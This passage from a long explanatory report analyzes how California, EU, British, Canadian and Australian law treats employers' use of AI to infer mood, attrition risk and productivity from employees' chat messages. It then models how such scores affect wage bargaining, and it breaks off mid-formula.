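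The law is harder to apply to a team average. The employer could argue that "Billing: 31% negative" describes a department, while the law protects "an individual's" emotional state. But the software usually scores each person's messages before averaging them, and the law bans making the inference, whether or not anyone sees it. If the product labels Dana "frustrated" before computing the average, the ban seems to apply to that step. The employer could answer that it uses the tool only for the average. It would have a better defense if it removed the names, gave a model a whole week of messages and asked for the most common complaints. Any of these defenses would be weaker if a manager compared two averages to work out Dana's score.

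If an AI notetaker writes, "Marcus sounded angry about the forecast," it has collected communications and inferred an individual's emotional state. But the employer bought the notetaker to produce minutes, so it can argue that it does not use the tool "for" inferring emotion. This defense would weaken if a manager searched the summaries for angry employees. The employer could avoid the problem by instructing the notetaker to leave out people's tone. If Marcus says, "I'm angry about this," the notetaker can probably quote him, since quoting him involves no inference.

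An attrition score such as "Dana: 34% likely to leave this year" predicts behavior, and the ban does not apply if the score uses only her pay, tenure and commute. If one of the inputs is her personal sentiment score, the tool has inferred her emotional state, as with the team average. The most difficult case is a language model that reads Dana's messages and returns only the percentage. It may respond to signs of frustration without mentioning emotion. An investigator could rewrite the messages in a calmer tone and see whether the percentage fell. A drop would show that tone affected the score, but not whether the model had inferred a feeling.

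### Safety, penalties and enforcement

AB 1883 lets employers use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" the tool does not do what the law bans. It is unclear whether an employer may infer emotions for safety reasons. Until July 2 it could not, because the safety exception excluded AI that inferred emotions. Legislators deleted that condition, and the word "or" seems to make safety a separate permission, so the wording favors employers. If that reading is correct, an employer could defend a burnout score, or a search for disgruntled staff, as a safety measure. A filter that catches "I'm bringing a gun tomorrow" doesn't need the exception, because it detects a threat without inferring emotions.

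The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and the law doesn't define a violation. Suppose an employer scores 1,000 employees every week for a year. If using the tool is a single violation, the maximum penalty is $500. If each employee counts as a violation, it is $500,000, and if each weekly score does, it is $26 million. The March draft set the penalty "per employee", but legislators removed those words in April.

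The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. In court they can also seek punitive damages, attorney's fees and an order to stop the practice. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), the California Farm Bureau told members in September that employees could sue too, but legislators had removed that right three weeks earlier. Employees' lawyers may still try to sue, because the signed text mentions a penalty that "an employee" may recover, and California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for civil penalties under the Labor Code, which now includes AB 1883.

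The state expects enforcement to cost about $2.6 million in the first year. The Labor Commissioner mainly handles unpaid wages and retaliation, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), so investigating software will be unfamiliar work. Employees also can't report a mood score they don't know about, and AB 1883 doesn't require employers to disclose their tools. A companion bill, AB 1898, would have required 90 days' notice before an employer introduced such a tool, but it did not pass the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

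### Discipline and dismissal under SB 947

SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers automated decision systems, meaning software whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. Mood, attrition and productivity scores can qualify. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the definition is not limited to products sold as AI and that the law covers employers of any size.

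The law sets out what an employer must do when it uses such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) gives the final wording:

1. The employer may not rely solely on the system.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision.
3. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
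4. When the employer announces the decision, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result. It must also name someone to contact.
5. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

Suppose a productivity score ranks Priya, the engineer who sends only six messages a week, last on her team, and her manager wants to dismiss her. A reviewer who talks to her teammates will learn how much she helps them. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data that produced the score, which could mean counting the same six messages again. A recount would catch a software error, but it wouldn't reveal whether the number of messages is a good measure of her work. The June version of the bill was stricter and required an "independent investigation", according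 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

Priya's right to see her data also shrank. Earlier drafts of the bill would have given her a copy of her data from the most recent 12 months, as CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows. With a copy, she might notice that the system had missed a channel where she answers most questions, which she could not learn from a description such as "message activity, January to June".

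The law does not define "primarily", so an employer that treats the score as one of five factors can say that it relied primarily on the manager's judgment. It would then not have to provide Priya with corroboration, notice or a description. However, once someone shows in an enforcement case that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

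This could matter in a dispute like the one at Meta, where the employees had been unable to obtain the company's records. But the rule applies only in cases under SB 947, and legislators removed workers' right to bring their own cases. Someone would also have to discover that the employer had used a system. The law doesn't define "termination", though the ordinary meaning includes a layoff. It also doesn't require human corroboration for decisions about pay, promotion or assignments.

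A union contract can waive SB 947 if it does so explicitly, sets out wages and working conditions, and protects workers from "algorithmic management". The law doesn't specify how much protection the contract has to provide, so a weak union might give up the law's protections for a vague promise, though a strong one could replace them with a complete ban on scoring messages.

### The ban on predicting behavior

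SB 947 is the second attempt at this law. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also wrote SB 7, which both houses passed in September 2025. SB 7 would have required employers to notify every worker an automated system would foreseeably affect, even if the employer never used the system to punish anyone. Newsom vetoed it. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill restricted employers' use of these systems too broadly.

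McNerney's new bill required notice only after a decision, but as introduced it also banned automated systems that predicted or inferred a worker's "behavior, beliefs, intentions, personality, or emotional state". The ban would have outlawed attrition scores for individual employees. By June it applied only if the employer intended to use the prediction in an employment decision, and the signed law doesn't include it.

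The signed law prohibits using a system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". The committee's June summary had "or" instead of "and", so the signed wording is considerably narrower.

| Version of SB 947 | Predicting that Dana will quit | Predicting that Priya will organize |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Banned | Banned |
| June 2026 | Banned if meant for an employment decision | Banned |
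| Signed | Allowed | Apparently banned only if the employer also acts against her |

An employer therefore seems to comply with SB 947 if it asks a model who is likely to start a union and then only watches Priya, though federal labor law may still prohibit the search. If the employer transfers her to a team where she knows nobody, it probably violates both laws.

### What employers objected to

Employers told legislators they wanted to keep tools such as software that detects unsafe driving or flags inappropriate behavior toward customers. The signed version of AB 1883 should allow both. Its safety exception probably covers the driving software, and a tool can flag an insulting reply to a customer without inferring that the employee was angry.

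The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also wanted one statewide rule, because different requirements in each city would be hard to follow. Both laws instead let cities and counties adopt stronger protections for employees.

The Farm Bureau complained that SB 947 regulates "low-risk applications" of automated systems and adds compliance costs. This objection was stronger against SB 7, because SB 947 requires no notices from an employer that never relies on a score to discipline or dismiss anyone. A better objection is that the rules are unclear, particularly in AB 1883. A careful employer can't tell from its text whether a chart of a department's mood is legal, and may have to choose between dropping a useful chart and risking a penalty of unknown size.

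### Privacy rights and notice

Dana may be able to use the California Consumer Privacy Act to find out whether she has a mood score. Since 2023 employees have had the right to see, correct and delete personal information that their employer holds, including inferences about them. The law covers only for-profit companies that have more than about $25 million in annual revenue or trade heavily in personal data. Employees can't sue if their employer refuses a request, because the law allows private suits only for data breaches.

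The state's privacy agency has also issued regulations on automated decisions, which SB 947 leaves in force. From January 1, 2027, companies covered by the privacy act must give notice before they use technology that replaces human judgment in decisions such as those about pay, promotion or dismissal, and must usually offer a way to opt out or appeal to a person. These rules probably don't cover a mood chart that a manager only looks at. But companies must also assess privacy risks before they use automated processing to infer employees' performance or behavior from systematic observation. This requirement seems to cover an attrition score drawn from messages.

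Other states mostly require notice. Since May 2022, New York employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use have had to notify new employees in writing and get their acknowledgment. The state can fine employers $500 for a first offense and up to $3,000 for repeated ones. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. An employer can comply with these laws by announcing that it may monitor all email, without mentioning that software will estimate who is unhappy. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and it prohibits uses that discriminate.

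California legislators considered going further with AB 2027, which would have banned using workers' personal information to train AI that replicates or replaces their jobs, a practice similar to the one behind the "second brain" agents in the Meta complaint. The bill stalled in committee. SB 238, which covered workplace surveillance tools, also stalled in committee, and its author canceled a July hearing, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2025).

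### Federal law and preemption

The Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act, both part of the same 1986 federal statute, have exceptions that let most employers read work accounts. Neither act limits what an employer may infer from a message it has lawfully obtained.

These laws protect personal accounts better. In 2009, a jury in New Jersey found that restaurant managers had violated the Stored Communications Act by using an employee's password to enter a private MySpace group where staff complained about work. If Dana's team moves its jokes to a group chat on personal phones, an employer that pressures one of them for a password risks similar liability.

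Federal officials have tried to limit state regulation of AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot undo AB 1883 or SB 947. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, Dana's employer could score her mood again, because no federal statute specifically bans inferring employees' emotions from their messages.

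## Limits in Europe and other countries

The European Union restricted emotion inference at work before California did, but its ban is narrower. It prohibits employers from using software to infer a worker's mood from their voice on a video call, but probably not from their written messages. General data protection law is a bigger obstacle to inferring mood from messages.

### The AI Act's ban on emotion inference

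The EU's AI Act bans selling or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, compared with $500 per violation under California's wider ban.

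The article that contains the ban does not mention biometric data (measurements of physical or behavioral characteristics such as a face, voice or way of walking). But the Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, approved in February 2025, applies that definition to the ban to make the ban consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

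The guidelines give one example about written text, in which software infers emotions from an article to define its style or tone. The Commission considers this outside the ban because text is not biometric data. An article is quite different from a message between colleagues, but by the same reasoning, inferring emotions from Dana's joke would also fall outside the ban.

| What the software uses to infer emotion | Banned, on the Commission's reading? |
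|---|---|
| The words of Dana's Teams messages | Probably not |
| The way she types | Yes |
| Her voice or face on a video call | Yes |
| A written transcript of the call | Unclear, but probably not if it uses only the words |
| A customer's voice on a support call | No |

A good purpose does not exempt a tool from the ban. The European Commission says the ban covers software that judges a team's emotional tone from video calls, even though such software typically aims to prevent conflict. A vendor also cannot avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. A call center may use emotion recognition to train an employee, but only if the results never reach human resources and cannot affect the employee's job.

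The Commission also reads the ban as covering intentions, although the ban's text mentions only emotions. Under that reading, the ban could apply to software that predicts from an employee's voice whether she intends to resign.

The guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide that the ban covers text. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by citing the doubtful reliability of emotion inference and the imbalance of power at work, and both reasons apply to chat messages. It is odd to ban inferences from voices as unreliable but allow inferences from words alone, since *The Language of Well-Being* found that listeners' judgments of mood were better than estimates based on word counts. For now, though, an employer that follows the Commission's reading can score the mood of typed messages without breaking the ban.

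### When a tool counts as high-risk

A tool outside the ban may still be "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that are legal but closely regulated. The category includes AI intended to make decisions affecting promotion or dismissal, to assign tasks based on someone's behavior or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the Commission's examples include tools for setting pay.

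The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as work performance, reliability or behavior. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) cites monitoring tools based on behavioral scoring as a case where the profiling rule matters. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says that having a manager make the final decision does not change the classification either.

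A productivity score that ranks Priya last on her team is therefore high-risk. An attrition score is also high-risk if the employer intends to use it in promotion decisions. The mood chart for the billing department is harder to classify because it does not evaluate anyone's performance or name anyone. But the software may score each employee's messages to produce the chart, and a regulator could consider that monitoring employees' behavior. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

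A system's classification under the EU AI Act depends on its intended purpose, which the vendor normally sets. A manager who asks a general-purpose assistant to rank engineers for dismissal gives it a new purpose. The employer can then become the system's "provider" and take on duties that would otherwise be the vendor's.

A provider has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, check the quality of its training data, and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system has to:

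- follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee the system
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- tell employees and their representatives before using it at work
- tell people when it helps make decisions about them

Someone whom such a decision seriously affects can also ask the employer to explain what part the system played in it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date for employment systems to December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by the new date are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch products before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus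 on AI has been published* says the amendment also clarified this grace period.

The amendment also weakened the duty of providers and employers to make sure their staff understand AI. They now only have to "support" improvement in that understanding, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that the Act made few references to the workplace to begin with.

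### Scoring chat messages under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers typed messages as fully as voices. If Dana's employer in Dublin wants to give every employee a weekly mood score based on chat messages, it first needs a legal basis. Consent is one possible basis, but employees must give it freely and be able to withdraw it without being penalized. In 2017 the EU's data protection regulators jointly advised that consent at work is highly unlikely to be valid, because few employees feel able to refuse their employer. Chat conversations also contain other people's messages, and Dana cannot consent on behalf of a colleague who replied to her.

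The employer could claim that it needs the scores to carry out Dana's employment contract, but she can correct invoices without being scored. That leaves "legitimate interests", which the employer must weigh against the employees' interests and rights.

The processing also has to be necessary. If an employer could learn what it wants to know about morale from an anonymous survey, scoring everyone's messages will probably fail this test. A filter for threats is more likely to pass, because a survey wouldn't reveal a threat on the day it was made. Abruzzo's proposed test for American employers would have included a similar requirement.

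The GDPR requires an additional justification, beyond legitimate interests, for processing data about health, union membership, religion and several other subjects. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this requirement extends to data that reveals such facts indirectly. A message like "Moving our call, infusion ran late" reveals something about the sender's health. A language model that reads all of a company's chat will process many such messages, and the employer can't remove them beforehand without analyzing them. This may be the most serious legal problem for a general mood score.

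Before starting, the employer almost certainly has to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, identify the risks to employees and set out how the employer will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator. The employer does not have to publish the assessment, so Dana may never see it.

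Dana has the right to a copy of her personal data, usually within a month. That should include her mood score, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that assessments of a person can be personal data. The employer can withhold details that would infringe her colleagues' rights. If the employer uses the score in an automated decision, she can also ask how it reached that decision. The court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must clearly explain the procedure it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

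Finally, the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. This restriction may apply even if a manager signs every dismissal letter. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. A manager who routinely dismisses the employees with the lowest scores could be in the same position as a bank that routinely rejects applicants with low credit scores. The rule wouldn't help Dana with a chart that managers only look at.

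### What courts and regulators weigh

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights set out the main factors for judging message monitoring. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its equipment, recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007. It confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

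The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. It said national courts should consider:

- whether the employer told the employee in advance that it might monitor messages, and how
- how much it monitored, for how long, who saw the results, and whether it read content or only recorded the flow of messages
- what legitimate reasons it had, with stronger reasons required for reading content
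- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose
- what safeguards the employee had, especially against the employer reading content without warning

A permanent mood score does badly on most of these factors because it uses the content of everyone's messages indefinitely, and employers can usually ask about morale instead. Announcing the score helps with the first factor but does not settle the others, because the court also said that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". In the United States, by contrast, a notice in the handbook is often enough.

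A search of one employee's messages after a credible accusation of fraud is much easier to defend. In *López Ribalta v. Spain* (2019), the same court even accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket whose manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. The filming lasted ten days and covered the area around the checkouts.

Regulators have punished some employers for monitoring office workers, though the fines can be small. In December 2024 the French regulator CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000. The company's software took regular screenshots and recorded employees as inactive if they did not type or move the mouse for a set period of three to 15 minutes. CNIL pointed out that employees in meetings or on the phone are also working. The company had not carried out an impact assessment.

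An employer can also break the rules by keeping email metadata, even if it never reads the messages. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined the regional government of Lombardy €50,000 for violations that included keeping employees' email metadata for 90 days. Italian law generally requires an agreement with worker representatives, or official permission, before an employer keeps records that would allow it to monitor staff.

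### German works councils

In Germany, employees may be able to stop a monitoring system before it starts. Workplaces with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, which represents the staff and is legally separate from any union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court has long applied this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whether or not the employer means to use it that way. Microsoft Teams qualifies because it records who did what and when.

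If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair. The council therefore has no permanent veto, but it can ask a court to stop an employer from going ahead without an agreement or a ruling from the board. The council can use the delay to bargain for other concessions.

A works agreement could allow a harassment filter, prohibit mood and attrition scores, set a minimum group size and require two people to approve any search for a named employee. It could also let the works council inspect the record of searches. This would address the employees' main difficulty with the products described earlier, which is that only administrators can see how they are used.

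Even a conciliation board cannot approve every kind of monitoring. In 2017 the Federal Labor Court struck down a board's ruling that let an insurer continuously record and compare the work of its claims staff. The court found that constantly measuring nearly everything they did seriously intruded on their personality rights, and that the employer's interest in distributing work better did not justify it. A score that counted all of Priya's messages and tasks would face much the same objection.

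A works council's power depends on whether the employer can see the data. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labor Court considered a company that let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The works council wanted the company to block ChatGPT, but the court refused because the employer had no access to the accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The result would probably have been different if staff had used company accounts whose prompts an administrator could search.

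Since 2021, German works councils that have to assess AI have been able to bring in an expert, generally at the employer's expense. But most workplaces there, particularly small ones, have no council. Some evidence suggests that involving workers need not make technology less useful. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to show that this would happen generally.

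### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's strictest rules on message analysis protect people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers employees and the self-employed. It prohibits platforms from using automated systems to:

- process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state
- process personal data about private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
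- predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action

If one courier writes to another in the app's chat, "Pay's down again. Everyone log off at six on Friday?", the platform is not allowed to feed that conversation to a language model or use the couriers' other data to predict who will log off. The first ban does not require biometric data, so it also covers feelings inferred from typed text. California's AB 1883 had a comparable ban on inferring protected activity, but legislators removed it.

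Some cases are still uncertain. A platform that predicts strikes for whole cities from anonymous data could argue that the bans cover only personal data, but that argument would fail if the platform processed each courier's records to make the forecast. It may also be unclear whether a courier's message to a customer about a late delivery is a private conversation.

The directive also gives workers a right to information about automated systems and to human review of important decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). But a directive sets goals that national laws must meet, so workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their country has passed such a law.

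Few countries had written the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian article based on reporting by EUobserver, adds Lithuania. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, report that Germany's upper house had urged the government to present a bill before the deadline. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that unions warn that other countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws.

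### Extending the bans to everyone

Dana is an ordinary employee, so these platform rules don't protect her. In December 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, asking the Commission to propose rules for all workers. The rules would prohibit employers from processing data about workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states, private communications, or time off duty. The proposed bans also cover data on freedom of association and collective bargaining, according to SCL's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*.

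These rules would close the gap for typed messages. They would also raise the question of whether Dana's joke to a friend on the company's Teams account is a private communication.

Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, and in its reply in March 2026 the Commission committed to very little. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak" (Agence Europe, *Algorithmic management at work*). The Commission has since included the subject in its plans for a Quality Jobs Act. From July to September it consulted unions and employers on several issues, including how to protect employees from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In August it was still unclear whether the Commission would propose new measures in every area (Angene, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible,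 hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes years.

Employers' organizations argue that existing law is enough and that more regulation would be expensive. They have a point about overlap. A German company that wants an attrition score may need an impact assessment under the GDPR, an agreement with its works council and, from December 2027, the notices and oversight that the AI Act requires. All three involve explaining the same software to different people. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament committee recommends Commission to propose EU directive on algorithmic management* predicts that Parliament's rules would require companies to rewrite policies and train human resources staff. Companies would also have to work out whom to consult in countries without works councils.

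These costs could fall heavily on smaller companies. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" already used AI or algorithmic management. Many of these companies won't have a data protection lawyer.

Aloisi and De Stefano reply that the existing laws leave gaps. The AI Act does not cover software too simple to count as AI, such as a formula that ranks people by messages sent, and a system can satisfy the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets. Both sides could be right, because lawmakers could let employers use one assessment for several laws and still ban mood scores. A clear ban might even save a careful company money, since it would no longer have to pay someone to work out whether the score is necessary.

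### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, and it remains bound by the European Court of Human Rights. Regulations from 2018 let businesses intercept messages on their own systems for purposes such as checking compliance with rules, if they make reasonable efforts to inform users. Data protection law determines whether an employer may also score those messages. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions, so employers can now let software make many serious decisions alone if they inform the person affected and offer human review. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, remain more restricted.

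Canadian rules vary by province. Ontario requires employers with at least 25 employees to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, but doesn't limit what they can do with the information under that requirement. Quebec goes further by requiring companies to tell people when they collect personal information with technology that can profile them, and to explain how to activate the profiling function. Profiling includes analyzing work performance. The Quebec rule could prevent compulsory productivity scores if it means that profiling must stay off until the employee turns it on, but how it applies to employers is less clear.

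A 2024 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada protects some employee messages. Two Ontario teachers recorded their complaints about work in a private, password-protected online document. Their principal found it open on a classroom laptop, scrolled through it and photographed it, and the school board reprimanded them. The court held that the Charter of Rights protected the teachers against an unreasonable search, even on a laptop the board owned. The Charter binds public bodies, so the decision would not directly help Dana at a private company.

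Australia's federal privacy law largely exempts private employers' handling of their own employee records. The state of New South Wales requires employers to give at least 14 days' written notice before they monitor computer use, including email, and to get a magistrate's permission for secret surveillance. It also bars them from blocking an email merely because a union sent it or because it concerns industrial matters. A filter that blocked messages containing "union" could therefore be illegal, but the prohibition doesn't stop an employer that has given notice from reading those messages.

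## How information about employees changes bargaining power

California's SB 947 limits how employers use scores to discipline or dismiss people, but not to set pay. If an employee's messages reveal that she can't move away from Ohio, her employer may give her a smaller raise than it would offer someone it feared losing.

Bargaining power is one side's ability to get a larger share of what the employment relationship produces. It depends partly on outside options, meaning the best alternative each side has if they fail to agree. Suppose Dana's work is worth $130,000 a year to the company, she could earn $90,000 elsewhere, and the company would make $10,000 if it replaced her. If she stays, the two sides together gain $130,000 − $90,000 − $10,000 = $30,000, called the surplus. If they split it equally, each gets $15,000 more than its outside option, so Dana earns $105,000 and the company keeps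 $25,000.

In general, if *y* is the value of her work, *o* her outside option, *p* the employer's outside option and *β* her share of the surplus, her wage is

*w* = *o* + *β*(*y* − *o* − *p*).

An offer of 110 from another company would raise Dana's pay to 115. If her employer found a cheaper replacement who would bring it 20, her pay would fall to 100.

The formula assumes that both sides know all these numbers, but they usually have to guess. *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2025) reports a survey of nearly 10,000 full-time workers in Germany. These workers turned down most outside offers, sometimes after several rounds of negotiation. Economists would expect this if neither side knows the other's alternatives. An employer that analyzes its employees' messages may have to guess less than they do.

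### Knowing who would leave

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce 130 and earn 100. Some have offers of 115 elsewhere and will leave unless the company matches them. The table shows the company's profit from each policy.

| Employees with offers | Hold pay at 100 | Raise everyone to 115 | Raise only those with offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 2,700 |

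Without scores, the company must either hold everyone's pay or raise it. If 60 of its 100 employees have offers, holding pay leaves it with 40 employees and a profit of 30 on each, so it does better by raising everyone's pay and earning 15 on all 100. Perfect attrition scores would let it raise pay for only the 60 with offers. Its profit would rise by 600, all of it from the other 40 employees, who would each lose a raise of 15.

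If only 20 of the 100 employees have outside offers, the company without scores would keep pay the same and let those 20 leave. With scores, it matches their offers and earns 300 more. The scores harm no one in this case, because the 20 earn 115 whether they stay or leave and the other 80 would not have received a raise anyway.

The difference is whether the company would otherwise have raised everyone's pay. If *s* is the share of employees with offers, a general raise is more profitable than holding pay when

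*s* > (*o* − *w*) / (*y* − *w*).

In the example, this threshold is 15/30, or half the staff. If the offers were 106, the threshold would be 20%. Scores are therefore most likely to cost employees money when many of them could leave, a small raise would keep them, and they are worth much more than they earn. Employees as a group would normally do well under these conditions.

Attrition scores can have this effect even though they are far from perfect. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the 60 people with offers and 15% of the other 40. The company gives raises to 48 people, including six without offers, and loses the 18 people with offers whom the tool missed. Its profit is (48 × 15) + (34 × 30) = 1,740, still more than it would make from a general raise.

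Employees can also reveal their offers. Caldwell and her co-authors found that many workers used an outside offer to improve their position with their current employer. If all 60 people did this, the company could make its 2,100 without any software. Scores help the company find people who would have left without asking for more.

Messages could also reveal that someone would stay for less than a full match. Suppose Priya shows her manager an offer of 115 after telling a friend on Teams that she'd stay for 105 because she likes her team. A manager who knew this could offer her 105. The scores would then lower pay even for someone with a good outside offer.

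Individual raises have limits, however. Caldwell and her co-authors also surveyed 772 German firms and found that 78% of their workers held jobs in which they could bargain individually. But the typical firm could adjust pay by 3% for people new to the labor market, 7% for experienced staff and 13% for managers, so few could offer the 15% raise in the example. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, which studied people with two jobs in Washington State, concluded that bargaining has a limited role in setting wages overall. Retention scores probably matter most for managers and for specialists who are hard to replace.

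Analyzing employees' communications could also widen existing pay gaps. In the German survey, women had worse outside options than men in the same occupation and asked for less, and the gender pay gap was 3 percentage points larger at firms that bargained individually. A company that gives raises only to people who seem likely to leave may give fewer of them to women, even if its software never uses gender.

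### Pay set from personal data

The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for a more extreme version of individual pay, in which companies use detailed data to pay people different and changing hourly rates for broadly similar work (*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, 2023). Drivers who find work through apps compared these systems to gambling and trickery.

The most detailed evidence comes from ride-hailing. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. Uber used to take a fixed percentage of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. In the following year, Uber's median cut rose, and its cut on some trips reached 50%. A few drivers earned more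 per hour, but most earned less, and they spent more time waiting for work.

This is good evidence that pay fell after the change, although other things may have changed that year. It doesn't show that Uber based pay on drivers' personal traits. Two drivers could receive different amounts because they were in different places, rather than because the software predicted which of them would accept less.

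Dubal and Wilneida Negrón, of the worker organization Coworker, looked for similar practices at ordinary employers. For Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages through ‘surveillance pay’*, they reviewed 500 vendors of AI products for managing workers. They judged 20 to be at high risk of enabling pay based on surveillance, and 16 of those connected their products to payroll or personnel systems. Five made products for customer service and four for health care. Some, such as Uniphore, analyze conversations.

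The review shows that employers can buy the necessary software, but Dubal and Negrón inferred its effects on pay from product features and did not measure wages. For example, a call center might use the same conversation score to coach an agent or to decide her bonus. Negrón told ABC News that employers often test the most intrusive data collection on workers with the least power, so such collection may be common in call centers long before it reaches executives.

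Employees may not notice when monitoring affects their pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* says that monitoring-based pay often takes the form of a threshold in the payroll software, an automatic deduction or a rule about who qualifies for a bonus, and rarely appears as a separate tool.

Employees may also object less to a low wage when a machine sets it. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 382 people who worked in the video game Minecraft. An AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but participants were no less motivated and did not see their treatment as less fair. They also reacted less emotionally to being judged by the AI than by a person. But Schlund and Zitek's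 participants criticized an AI observer more than a human one. People who need their wages to pay rent may also react differently from people playing a game.

None of these studies measured whether an employer changed anyone's pay because of what they wrote in an email or chat message.

### Monitoring effort

Monitoring can also lower the pay of people who work hard. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explained why with a simple model. An employer that can't watch everyone has to pay enough that employees are afraid to lose their jobs. The lowest wage that stops them from shirking is

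*w* = *z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*a* + *b* + *r*)

where

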